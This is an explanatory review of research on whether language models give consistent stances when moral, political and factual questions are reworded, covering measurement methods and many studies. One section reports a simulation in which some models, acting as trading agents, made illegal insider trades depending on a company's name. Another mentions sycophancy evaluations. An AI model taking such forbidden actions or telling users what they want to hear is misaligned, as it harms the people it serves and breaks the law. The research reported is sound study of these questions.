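# Inconsistent answers from language models to reworded questions, and whether users can tell

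## What a shift in stance is and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask them factual questions and also disputed ones, such as whether an invasion had any justification or whether euthanasia is acceptable. The position in the answer sometimes depends on how the person worded the question. Researchers mostly study this by asking a model the same question in several wordings and comparing the answers, a method that involves a number of choices that change the result.

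In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, for example, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models which side is justified in the Kashmir dispute between India and Pakistan. They used three versions of the question, which differed in synonyms and sentence structure. GPT-5 favoured India in most versions and Pakistan in at least one. Seven other models also switched sides at least once, and only GPT-4o favoured the same side in all three versions.

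Other rewordings do more than swap synonyms. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses matched pairs of statements on ten political topics. In one pair, both statements propose British military assistance in the war in Ukraine, but one refers to "the Ukrainian government" and "Russia's unprovoked invasion", the other to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". Across all such pairs, changing the terms moved a model's answer to the opposite side of the issue 16.9% of the time for seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and 4.2% for three closed models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

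### Why two answers can differ

Stance here means the position an answer takes on a question: for, against, neutral, or declining to answer. A stance flip is a change in that position between two versions of a question. Some studies use a narrower definition. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues count a reversal only when the two answers fall on opposite sides of the midpoint of a five-point scale, so their 16.9% figure excludes shifts from support to neutrality.

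Measuring a flip also requires deciding which stance each answer takes. This is trivial for multiple-choice questions. For free text, researchers usually give the job to a second language model, and an answer it misreads looks the same as a flip. Alali and colleagues checked 60 labels by hand and found 58 correct, which is reassuring for short, direct answers. But in *Framing the Narrative*, the free-text reversal rate of the open-weight models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which of three judge models labeled the answers. A free-text flip rate from a single judge therefore needs a wide margin of error.

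Once the labels are in place, a difference between two answers can have four sources.

A **paraphrase** is a rewording that asks the same thing, so that the same answer is appropriate. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) includes a large set of such questions, such as the pair "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" The researchers rejected some rewordings because they changed the question. One original asked whether the government should provide undocumented immigrants with a route to citizenship, and the rejected version asked whether offering one is the government's responsibility. A person could think the government should provide a route without thinking it is responsible for doing so. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues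 (2026) guard against such changes by filtering their rewordings. They discard those that share too many words with the original, ask a language model whether both versions request the same information, and use a separate classifier to check that each version implies the other. Human annotators then agreed in 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs that the two questions asked the same thing.

A **framing change** keeps the facts and the options but presents them differently. The Ukraine pair is an example, since "regime" and "unprovoked" imply judgements, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge. Another is reversing a question so that "yes" means what "no" meant before. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares two ways of doing this, swapping the verb "approve" for "oppose" and recasting the whole question, and finds that neither yields a perfect logical complement. People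 have trouble with reversals too. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues tested six students, who were less consistent on negated policy statements than on paraphrased ones.

**Added context** keeps the question's wording the same but puts other text before it, such as an argument, a long document or a description of the person asking. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), persuasion that supplied relevant facts changed GPT-5's stated beliefs in as many as 72.7% of cases. Some of those changes may be reasonable, which is a reason to separate them from paraphrase effects.

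**Sampling variation** is the difference between a model's answers to an identical prompt. A model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. Alali and colleagues set the temperature to 0.9 and collected one answer per version, so the Kashmir answers could differ by chance alone. Suppose a model favours India with probability 0.9 under every version. Three answers, one per version, will disagree 27% of the time ($1 - 0.9^3 - 0.1^3$). If that probability is 0.5, they will disagree 75% of the time. The Kashmir answers therefore show that a user can get opposite positions, but not that the wording caused them.

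Researchers can handle this randomness in two ways. They can switch it off, as Faghih and colleagues do, so that the model always continues with its most likely token. This removes the noise but hides how strongly the model preferred that token, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference produce the same output. Or they can ask each version of the question many times. Ceron and colleagues drew 30 answers per prompt and accepted a stance only if the 95% confidence interval for the share of positive answers excluded both 0.45 and 0.55. Repetition takes more computation but gives more useful data.

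### How a base model becomes an assistant

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in text from the web, books and other sources. Given a question, a base model may answer it, add more questions, or continue as if writing a forum argument, since all of these occur in its training text. The developers then train it further on example conversations in which an assistant responds helpfully, a step called instruction tuning. Next, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind that the raters prefer. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Safety tuning is the part of this later training that aims to make the model avoid harmful answers and handle sensitive subjects carefully. Developers rarely do it as a separate stage, and instead mix refusals and cautious answers into the example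 conversations and reward similar behaviour in the comparisons. On a contested question, such training can teach a model to decline, set out both sides, or disclaim any opinion, and it can do so more thoroughly for some wordings than for others. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (Liu and Ren, 2026) describes a general pressure on models to be "reliable information conduits" that hold back views of their own. The provider then puts the finished model into a product and adds a deployment configuration: standing instructions, filters, web search, and sometimes routing between several models. A change to any of these can change a chatbot's answer.

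### Counting the wordings that agree

The plainest measure takes the answer to each wording and asks how many agree. If a question has $R$ wordings and $a_r$ is the answer to wording $r$, the share of wordings with the most common answer is

$$S = \max_c \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbb{1}[a_r = c],$$

where $c$ runs over the possible stances and the bracket counts 1 when the answer matches. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, put dilemmas about a self-driving car to two Llama 3 models in five paraphrases each, and at least four of the five answers agreed in 75.9% of cases. A figure like that needs a baseline. Coin tosses would reach four out of five 37.5% of the time, and with only two options three out of five must always agree. Stricter criteria give lower numbers. Ceron and colleagues required the same answer under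 all six of their instruction templates, and the models they tested, now several generations old, managed this for between 35.9% of statements (Llama 2 7B) and 82.8% (GPT-3.5).

A flip rate picks one wording as the reference and counts departures from it:

$$F = \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=2}^{R} \mathbb{1}[a_r \neq a_1].$$

The flip rate depends on which wording serves as the reference. If four wordings out of five draw support and the fifth draws opposition, the flip rate is 25% when one of the four is the reference and 100% when the fifth is. Papers also use the term for different quantities. Faghih and colleagues, who work with factual and mathematical questions, define the flip rate as the share of originally correctly answered questions for which the majority answer across the paraphrases is wrong. Their mismatch rate is the share of all questions on which the original answer differs from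 that majority, and they separately report how many sets of paraphrases contain any conflict. Results can differ widely depending on the measure. For GPT-3.5 on a test of short factual questions, majority accuracy was only 2.3 percentage points lower than accuracy on the original wording, but the mismatch rate was 21.8% and 39.8% of the sets contained conflicting results. Two papers may therefore report "inconsistency" figures that differ by a factor of two without contradicting each other.

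The last example, in which the average stayed steady while individual answers changed, illustrates what Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) call prompt multiplicity. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, they say that a benchmark exhibits prompt multiplicity if at least one of its questions draws different answers under two prompt structures, and they focus on structures that perform about equally well overall. Ganesh (2025), in *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity*, contrasts this with two older ideas: model multiplicity, where several equally accurate models disagree about individual cases, and prompt sensitivity, where researchers mainly look for the prompt that scores best. Prompt multiplicity concerns one fixed model and the individual person who happened to use one prompt rather than another.

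Ganesh and colleagues measure it in two ways. Ambiguity, $\alpha$, is the proportion of the $n$ questions in a benchmark whose answer can change at all:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{i,j}\mathbb{1}[G(p^i(x_k)) \neq G(p^j(x_k))],$$

where $G(p^i(x_k))$ is the model's choice for question $x_k$ under prompt structure $p^i$. Self-consistency belongs to a single question and is the probability that two randomly chosen structures give the same choice. On a set of medical questions called Med-HALT, accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between structures, while more than half the questions changed their answer under at least one of them. Ambiguity has an awkward property, however. It takes the worst pair of prompts, so it can only rise as researchers try more of them, and a study with fifty wordings will report more ambiguity than a study with five even if the model is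 the same. Self-consistency does not grow in this way. The prompt structures in this work also include changes such as shuffled answer options, so its percentages are not paraphrase rates.

### Correcting for agreement by chance

A model that supports nearly everything will agree with itself across wordings without much effort. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic originally for agreement among human raters, tries to correct for this. Applied to language models, it treats each wording as a rater. Let there be $N$ questions and $R$ wordings, and let $n_{ic}$ be the number of wordings of question $i$ that draw answer $c$. Observed agreement $\bar P$ is the share of pairs of wordings that match, averaged over questions, and expected agreement $P_e$ comes from how common each answer is overall:

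$$\bar P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1)}{R(R-1)}, \qquad P_e = \sum_c \left(\frac{\sum_i n_{ic}}{NR}\right)^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Jin and colleagues obtained 0.56 for their two Llama models, which is moderate agreement by the usual convention (above 0.4 is moderate and above 0.6 is substantial).

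The correction for chance agreement can be too large when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in five wordings each, giving the same answer to all five wordings on 90 questions and splitting four to one on the other 10. Observed agreement is 96%. If about half the answers support the proposition and half oppose it, kappa is 0.92. If all the answers are supportive except the 10 stray ones, the agreement expected by chance rises to 96.08% and kappa falls slightly below zero, even though the answers are equally inconsistent in both cases. Kappa is informative when the questions draw a good mix of supporting and opposing answers, and it should be reported with the raw agreement.

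### Separating wording from chance: a worked example

All of these measures use one answer per wording. Repeated sampling instead measures how often the model gives each answer to each wording. Suppose a researcher asks a model the same question in five wordings, many times each, allows only "support" or "oppose" as answers, and gets the following results.

| Wording | Share of answers that support | Preferred answer | Chance that two answers to this wording disagree |
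|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | support | 9.5% |
| B | 0.90 | support | 18% |
| C | 0.95 | support | 9.5% |
| D | 0.40 | oppose | 48% |
| E | 0.90 | support | 18% |

The average support rate $\bar p$ is 0.82. If each answer counts as 1 for support and 0 for opposition, the variance of all the answers together is $\bar p(1-\bar p) = 0.82 \times 0.18 = 0.1476$, and it splits exactly into two parts:

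$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r p_r(1-p_r)}_{\text{within wordings: } 0.1030} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r (p_r-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between wordings: } 0.0446}.$$

Wording therefore explains $0.0446/0.1476$, or about 30%, of the variance. The rest is sampling variation.

The same data can be used to calculate how often two users would get opposite answers. If both type the same wording $r$, their answers disagree with probability $2p_r(1-p_r)$, which averages about 21% over the five wordings. If they type different wordings $r$ and $s$, the probability is $p_r + p_s - 2p_rp_s$, which averages about 32% over the ten possible pairs. Using different wordings therefore adds about 11 percentage points of disagreement on average, and nearly all of this comes from wording D. Pairs drawn from the other four wordings disagree only about 14% of the time, but pairs that include D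 disagree about 58% of the time, even though the explained share is only 30%.

With only one answer per wording, the researcher would be unlikely to see any of this. All five answers would agree 29% of the time, making the model look perfectly consistent. A model with no wording effect and a support rate of 0.90 for every wording would still give at least one dissenting answer 41% of the time.

Published work makes a similar split between variation from sampling and variation from wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling variation as the standard deviation over ten repeats of one prompt, and wording variation as the standard deviation over 30 rewordings with the randomness switched off. If a model refuses so often that fewer than two valid answers remain, the sampling figure is undefined, because a zero would make a model that always refuses look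 like one with a perfectly firm view. The effect of wording also depends on what is being measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts account for about 36% of the variance in how original the outputs are. They account for only 4% of the variance in how many ideas the outputs contain, while repeated sampling from the same model accounts for 34%. These percentages don't carry over to other tasks, and results from creative tasks are weak evidence about political ones.

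### Divergence, and what it does to confident models

Some studies compare the whole distribution of answers under two wordings without first reducing it to a preferred answer. The usual tool is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the possible stances, with $M$ their average,

$$D_{JS}(P\|Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac12 \sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}.$$

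The measure is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no answer in common. Moore and colleagues extend it to several wordings by measuring how far each distribution lies from a central one. On their scale, a complete change of answer between two options scores only about 0.46, so a score that looks moderate can mean an almost complete reversal.

Two models can both reverse their preferred answer and still differ widely in divergence. If one goes from 55% support to 45%, the divergence is about 0.007 bits. If the other goes from 88% to 12%, it is about 0.471 bits, some 65 times as much. Counting flips would give both models the same score. Divergence can even be higher for a model that keeps its preferred answer than for one that reverses it. A drop from 95% support to 60% gives 0.14 bits, about nineteen times the divergence of the first model's reversal.

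This penalty is partly fair. Two users of the hesitant model disagree about half the time whatever they type, so the rewording makes almost no difference to them. Two users of the confident model disagree 21% of the time when they use the same wording and 79% of the time when they use different ones. Divergence therefore ranks the models correctly by how much difference a rewording makes. It is misleading as a measure of whether a model has a settled position, because a model that hovers near 50% can change sides after a slight change in wording and still score very well. The same problem affects any comparison between hesitant and confident models, including the one that Moore and colleagues draw between base models and their tuned versions. A study can mostly avoid it by reporting support rates together with the number of reversals.

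### When an answer ought to change

None of these measures shows whether a change was a mistake. A workable test is whether the difference between the two questions gives a reason for a different answer.

Sometimes a change in the question justifies a change in the answer. A user may ask what experts generally hold about a disputed claim and then ask for the model's own view. Liu and Ren, who built an experiment on this contrast, argue that a good answer reports the experts' view in the first case and takes a position in the second. A model could say that most specialists favour a policy and then argue against it without contradicting itself, though a careless coding scheme would record a change in stance. On a settled point in chemistry, however, the model should give the textbook answer even when asked for its personal view. Closely related questions can also deserve different answers.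 Someone may oppose euthanasia morally and still not want the law to forbid it. Moore and colleagues give this example, and for that reason they expect less agreement across different questions on a topic than across paraphrases of one question. They also point out that a model simulating a varied population should give varied answers. New evidence in the prompt is another good reason for a model to change its answer.

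The asker's politics are a poor reason for an answer to change. Whether the United States should send military aid to Israel does not depend on who is asking, although an answer may sensibly explain different things to different people. Loaded terms are harder to judge. A question that calls an invasion unprovoked contains a claim, which an answer may accept or dispute. But the description does not change the war itself, so there is no obvious reason for the answer on whether Britain should send weapons to change. A model that changes its answer to match the wording is probably responding to the asker's side more than to the question.

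A consistent answer can still be wrong. Ganesh and colleagues describe two versions of Llama 3 8B that made the same error on a question about a pregnant patient and a test for Lyme disease. When they shuffled the answer options, the base model's choice changed, which might have warned an attentive user. The tuned version chose tetracycline every time, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, yet it would score higher on every measure above. Political questions often have no answer key that would expose a consistent error. Alali and colleagues asked nine models in three wordings whether China is committing human rights violations in Xinjiang. DeepSeek's model took the Chinese government's side every time and the other eight took the opposite side every time, so all nine were consistent but they cannot all be right.

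## Rewording experiments on moral and political questions

Moore and colleagues built the ValueConsistency dataset in 2024 to test whether language models answer value questions consistently enough for anyone to say they hold particular values. It contains roughly 760 distinct questions on 180 topics, each in about five wordings. The published figure of about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics counts every paraphrase and translation separately. GPT-4 proposed controversial topics, such as euthanasia, and uncontroversial ones, such as national parks, for the United States, China, Germany and Japan, and then wrote the questions and paraphrases. The researchers read all the English paraphrases and removed only three of the 657 on controversial topics for changing the meaning.

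They put the questions to eight chat models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent across paraphrases as people were. The chat models were less consistent on controversial topics, though the gap varied a lot, while base models were more even across topics. Across related questions on one topic, Llama 3 70B was more than twice as consistent when the topic was uncontroversial, but for GPT-4o the difference was only about 17%. Llama 3's inconsistency score was about 0.4 on euthanasia, where 0.46 would be a complete reversal, and 0 on women's rights. Both scores compare answers to different questions on a topic, so some of the variation in answers may be reasonable.

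Two of the researchers later emphasized different parts of this result. In *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Diyi Yang says that large models are generally "pretty consistent", sometimes more so than people. Jared Moore says in the same article that they are "incredibly inconsistent on controversial topics", and that nobody should therefore ascribe such values to them. Both statements fit the data, because Yang is describing the averages and Moore is describing the topics on which the models were least consistent.

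### The comparison with people

The human comparison covers 165 people and only controversial American topics in English. 81 people answered several paraphrases of the same question, and 84 answered related questions on one topic. On related questions, average inconsistency was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3, so the model appears more consistent.

Part of the models' lead may come from the scoring. The researchers could read the probability a model gave each answer option, but they had only a yes or a no from each person, so they scored every human answer as 100% certain. A person who says yes to one wording and no to another therefore gets the maximum penalty. A hesitant model's score barely changes when its preferred answer does, so it can score better than a hesitant person who switches answers just as often. Converting the models' probabilities into single choices before scoring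 would have been fairer.

The procedure may also have helped the people, because each participant in the paraphrase group saw all the wordings of a question and could recognise the repetition and stick to the first answer. A model normally receives each prompt with no memory of the others. These effects work in opposite directions, and the published averages don't show which is larger. The result is good evidence that large models of 2024 were not far less consistent than people, but weak evidence that they were more consistent.

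### Political questionnaires

Ceron and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in the same year. They tested models on 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. These applications are online questionnaires that match voters with parties. ChatGPT wrote three paraphrases of each statement. On a sample of 50 statements, six students' own answers to the original and a paraphrase agreed with a kappa of 0.90. Llama 2 70B scored 0.89, but the other five models, including GPT-3.5, scored only 0.52 to 0.66.

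The two studies largely agree on paraphrases. Both found that the largest open models performed about as well as people, and Ceron and colleagues found that smaller ones performed worse. GPT-3.5 is a partial exception, since its paraphrase score was mediocre even though the researchers class it among the big models. Much of the pessimism comes from other tests, above all negated and reversed statements, on which every model did far worse than the students.

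Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. Most earlier work with the test had forced models to pick one of the multiple-choice options. They found that models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose, and that answers also changed with paraphrasing and with how the prompt forced a choice. The answers differed again when the questions were open-ended. Haller and colleagues (2024) also tested paraphrases of the questionnaire. According to the summary in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), they found that some paraphrases caused large swings and even reversed the model's decision.

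A newer study, *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), helps explain how answers to the questionnaire can look stable item by item while the overall political score moves. It compares the official items with paraphrased ones in English, Spanish and French. The answers to the two versions correlated at between 0.79 and 0.97, depending on the model and language. But GPT-3.5's economic score, on an axis from −10 to 10, differed between languages by 2.125 points with the official items and by −0.031 with the paraphrased ones. A correlation does not reflect a small shift in the same direction on many items, and such shifts add up in the total. Anyone who reports that a model's politics differ between languages should therefore try more than one version of the questionnaire.

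### Opinion questions and short dilemmas

In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions about technology, public policy, work and education, each in five paraphrases. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at the minimum randomness setting. For DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 90% of answers matched the majority answer for that question. The share was somewhat lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

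A figure of 90% still means one answer that differed from the majority for every two questions. Depending on how these answers cluster, between a sixth and a half of the questions drew at least one.

Some of those differences probably arose because the paraphrases changed the meaning of the question. One original question is whether higher education should be free for students. Its paraphrases include whether it would be "fair" to make university accessible "without financial burden", and whether students should have a right to attend without paying tuition fees. Financial burden can include rent and food, and a person can support free tuition as a policy without regarding it as a right. A single author checked all the paraphrases and corrected about 7% of them, so it is unknown whether a second reader would have accepted the rest.

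The models differ much more in kappa, which is 0.64 to 0.67 for the three more consistent ones and about 0.31 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Alhetelah and Ahmad read the low values as greater sensitivity to wording. But GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 also gave the same answer as each other 92.9% of the time, as one would expect if both said yes to nearly everything, and kappa is misleading for models that do. Alhetelah and Ahmad also suggest that training and reasoning design matter more than size, but this is hard to test with these data because the developers of four of the five models have not disclosed their sizes.

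The most recent models in this group of studies did better, but the test was very small. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model answered in "instant" mode and in "thinking" mode, where it generates intermediate reasoning before its answer. Ten of the scenarios came in two equivalent wordings, and every model gave the same verdict on at least nine of these ten pairs in each mode. Across the five models, the verdict changed with the wording twice in instant mode and four times in thinking mode, so thinking did not improve consistency.

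Madur concludes that these models are "substantially more robust to paraphrase" than earlier research would have predicted, but ten pairs are too few to support that conclusion. A model that keeps its verdict on only 80% of such pairs overall would still score nine or ten out of ten 38% of the time. Madur also asked for three answers to every prompt, and the same wording produced different verdicts on between none and seven of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. A single reversal in ten pairs is not clearly more than would occur without rewording.

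### Longer dilemmas and the noise floor

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) has the best control for chance. It used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. Each model judged every original post three times, and the most common verdict served as the reference. Another model then edited the posts, and the four models judged the edited versions.

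Small edits, such as deleting one sentence, changing the weather or adding an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5% of verdicts. When the models judged the unedited posts again, their verdicts changed on 4–13% of them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of small edits is largely within this noise.

That is broadly convincing, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The 7.5% compares one new verdict with a majority of three, while the 4–13% seems to be the share of posts on which three verdicts were not unanimous. If a model has two plausible verdicts for a post, a single new verdict will differ from the majority only about a third to two-thirds as often as three verdicts will fail to be unanimous. The comparable noise would then be between 1% and 9%, so the edits may have had a small effect on the steadier models.

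Changing the narrative voice had a much larger effect. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's vocabulary, changed 24.3% of verdicts, well above any estimate of the noise. In 37.9% of all the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the small edits but flipped when the voice changed. These retellings are not strict paraphrases. They keep the events, but a reader may trust a participant's account of a quarrel less than a neutral narrator's. They also remove the forum's customs along with its vocabulary, so the result does not show that grammatical person alone made the difference.

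### Simulated decisions

All the experiments described so far ask for an opinion or a verdict. In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) of the Aithos Foundation studied what models do in a simulation. Seven models each played a trading agent at a company in financial trouble. The agent receives a tip about an unannounced merger and can trade on it, which would be illegal. The researchers wrote 36 variations of the scenario and ran each one 300 times per model.

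Llama 3.3 70B made the illegal trade in 43% of runs when the company was called Meridian Partners and in 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. With 300 runs for each name, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about seven percentage points, so the name, or something that goes with it, changed the model's behaviour. Across all the variations, the rates for Llama, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2 each varied by 70 to 88 percentage points, while the rates for the Claude and GPT models stayed near zero.

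Changing a company's name alters an irrelevant detail rather than paraphrasing the request. Some of the full rewrites also changed several things at once, including names and small numbers such as the size of a loss. None of these changes is a good reason to break the law, so the finding still shows inconsistency. But the 88-point range is the difference between the highest and lowest results among many versions, not the change to expect when a user rewords a request once.

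Henselmans and Prinzhorn infer that the unstable models match linguistic patterns rather than apply a moral rule. The experiment shows that wording affects the decision, but not how. The near-zero rates also do not prove that Claude and GPT models are stable in general. A model with a very strong tendency to refuse will give almost the same answer to every wording of this scenario, but might vary more on one where the right course is less obvious.

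In mid-2026, participants on an AI safety training course ran a similar experiment on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves honestly and safely. They applied 26 kinds of variation, including changes of format and tone, to two or three prompts from each of three evaluations, and tested 14 models. They ran the original prompts 20 times and each variation four times. In the evaluation of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), nearly every model's score varied more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording. The results for honesty and persuasion were less clear, and the direction of the change mostly differed from model to model. The project gives a reason to vary the wording of such tests, but it used too few original prompts to give a usable estimate of how often wording matters.

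### Questions with a right answer

Rewording also changes models' answers to uncontroversial questions. In July 2026, Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, checking the paraphrases much more strictly than any of the opinion studies did. Average accuracy mostly changed by less than five percentage points. Yet GPT-4.1 gave conflicting results for 30% of the paraphrase sets on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and for 15% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It had solved 94% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, gave conflicting results for 48% of the GSM8K sets.

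These numbers look worse than the opinion study's 90% consistency mostly because they are counted differently. A set conflicts if even one paraphrase produces a different result, and by that standard the opinion study's conflict rate is between 17% and 50%. Factual sets can also conflict because the model answers one wording incorrectly and declines to answer another, which is hardly a change of position.

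GPT-4.1 was least stable on SimpleQA, where it answered only 38% of questions correctly. On the same test, Llama 3.1 8B gave conflicting answers in just 4% of sets because it declined nearly every question. Models seem to be most sensitive to wording when they have partial knowledge, and steadier when they can answer correctly or reliably refuse to guess.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in design at least as much as in their results.

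| Study | What changed | Form of the answer | Answers per wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Paraphrases | Mostly multiple choice | Option probabilities |
| Ceron and colleagues | Paraphrases, negations, reversals | Two labels | 30 |
| Alali and colleagues | Paraphrases | Short free text | 1, with high randomness |
| Alhetelah and Ahmad | Loose paraphrases | Yes, No or Neither | 1, with randomness minimised |
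| Madur | Ten pairs of scenarios | Two verdicts | 3 |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Small edits, narrative voice | Five verdicts | 3 for originals, 1 for edits |
| Henselmans and Prinzhorn | Names, wording, format | A simulated trade | 300 |
| Faghih and colleagues | Strictly checked paraphrases | Free text | 1, with randomness off |

The last column matters most for the more alarming claims. Alali and colleagues report that all nine of their models changed stance at least once under simple paraphrasing, and that Mistral did so in 11 cases. They collected only one answer per wording, with high randomness, so an unknown share of those reversals is sampling variation.

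How a model is asked to answer can matter more than how the question is worded. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time between a prompt that asked for the explanation first and one that moved the instructions into the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). They describe these choices as the largest source of changed verdicts in their study, though this sample had equal numbers of each type of verdict and so probably included more ambiguous cases than the full set. Moore and colleagues found smaller and less regular effects. Two of their models were 27% and 57% more consistent across related questions in multiple choice than in free text, while Llama 2 was 20% less consistent.

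A model can answer differently in two formats without changing its position. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tests models on politicians' social media posts and looks at why different ways of asking produced different stances. In some responses, the model wrote that the post gave too little context, avoided taking a side, or dealt with a secondary issue. When the same model is forced to pick an option, the two answers appear to conflict, even though the first took no position.

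How strict the paraphrases are explains some of the remaining gap, but not all of it, because the strictest study still found many conflicts. The choice of models also matters, although a model's size does not reliably predict its consistency. Ceron and colleagues found that reliability rose with the number of parameters, and Faghih and colleagues found the same within the Qwen 3 family, where generating a long chain of reasoning before the answer also helped. But *Whose Side Are You On?* compares sizes within four families and finds that larger models are more politically consistent only in the DeepSeek family.

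Controversial questions probably produce more reversals because a model's probabilities for the possible answers are often close to even, so a slight change in wording, or chance alone, can change the answer. In the Reddit study, the verdicts that varied most on repetition also changed most after an edit, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 depending on the model, and verdicts were most fragile in cases where nobody was to blame. A study that selects disputed questions will therefore find more reversals than one with a broad mix, and it has a greater need to collect repeated answers to each wording.

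## Experiments that reverse the question or add the asker's opinion

Every model that Ceron and colleagues tested handled reversed statements far worse than their students did. Such failures are hard to interpret because the model may misread the negation, prefer one option however the question is worded, or just tend to say "no". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) separated the last two causes in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, published in PNAS.

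### When "yes" means acting and when it means doing nothing

Researchers gave language models and people moral dilemmas in which someone can either act or leave things as they are. One dilemma, described in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, is whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health.

Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing even where acting would have better results. Yes-no bias is a preference for one of the two words. A researcher who only asks "Should I act?" cannot tell them apart, since "no" satisfies both. They come apart when the same dilemma also appears with the meaning of the words exchanged, for example as "Should I refrain from acting?" Let $y_1$ be the share of "yes" answers to the question about acting and $y_2$ the share of "yes" answers to the question about refraining. The model then recommends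 action at the rate $y_1$ under one wording and $1-y_2$ under the other, which gives

$$\text{preference for action} = \frac{y_1 + (1-y_2)}{2}, \qquad \text{lean towards "no"} = \frac{(1-y_2) - y_1}{2}.$$

Suppose a model says "yes" to 20% of the questions about acting and 40% of the questions about refraining. It recommends action 20% of the time under the first wording and 60% under the second, so its usual advice reverses. On average it recommends action 40% of the time, a mild preference for inaction, and its lean towards "no" is 20 percentage points. A study that used only the question about acting would report that the model favours inaction in 80% of cases and would attribute this entire preference to omission bias.

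Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. PsyPost reports that they did so whether or not the action broke a moral rule. A moral principle might explain why a model refuses to lie or steal for a good outcome, but it can't explain a reluctance to act when no rule is at stake. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", which the human participants did not. The researchers trace this bias to the tuning that produces chatbots.

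The two wordings should get the same advice if the person has to choose, because not acting is then the same as refraining. With some phrasings, however, answering "no" to both "Should I act?" and "Should I refrain?" is coherent if neither course is required, and answering "yes" to both is coherent if the question is whether each is acceptable. This may explain a few of the contradictions, but it is a weak defence of the advice, because someone who asks whether to act and hears "no" will take it as a recommendation against acting.

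### Changing the labels on the options

Researchers can avoid "yes" and "no" by describing two options and asking the model to name one. The options then need labels and an order, which also affect the answer.

Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave models dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Each prompt described two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", with different people or animals dying in each. Takemoto used many such choices to estimate how much a model favours, for example, the young over the old. He concluded that the models' preferences broadly matched people's on points such as sparing humans over pets, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 deviated.

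Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B and got virtually identical results. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

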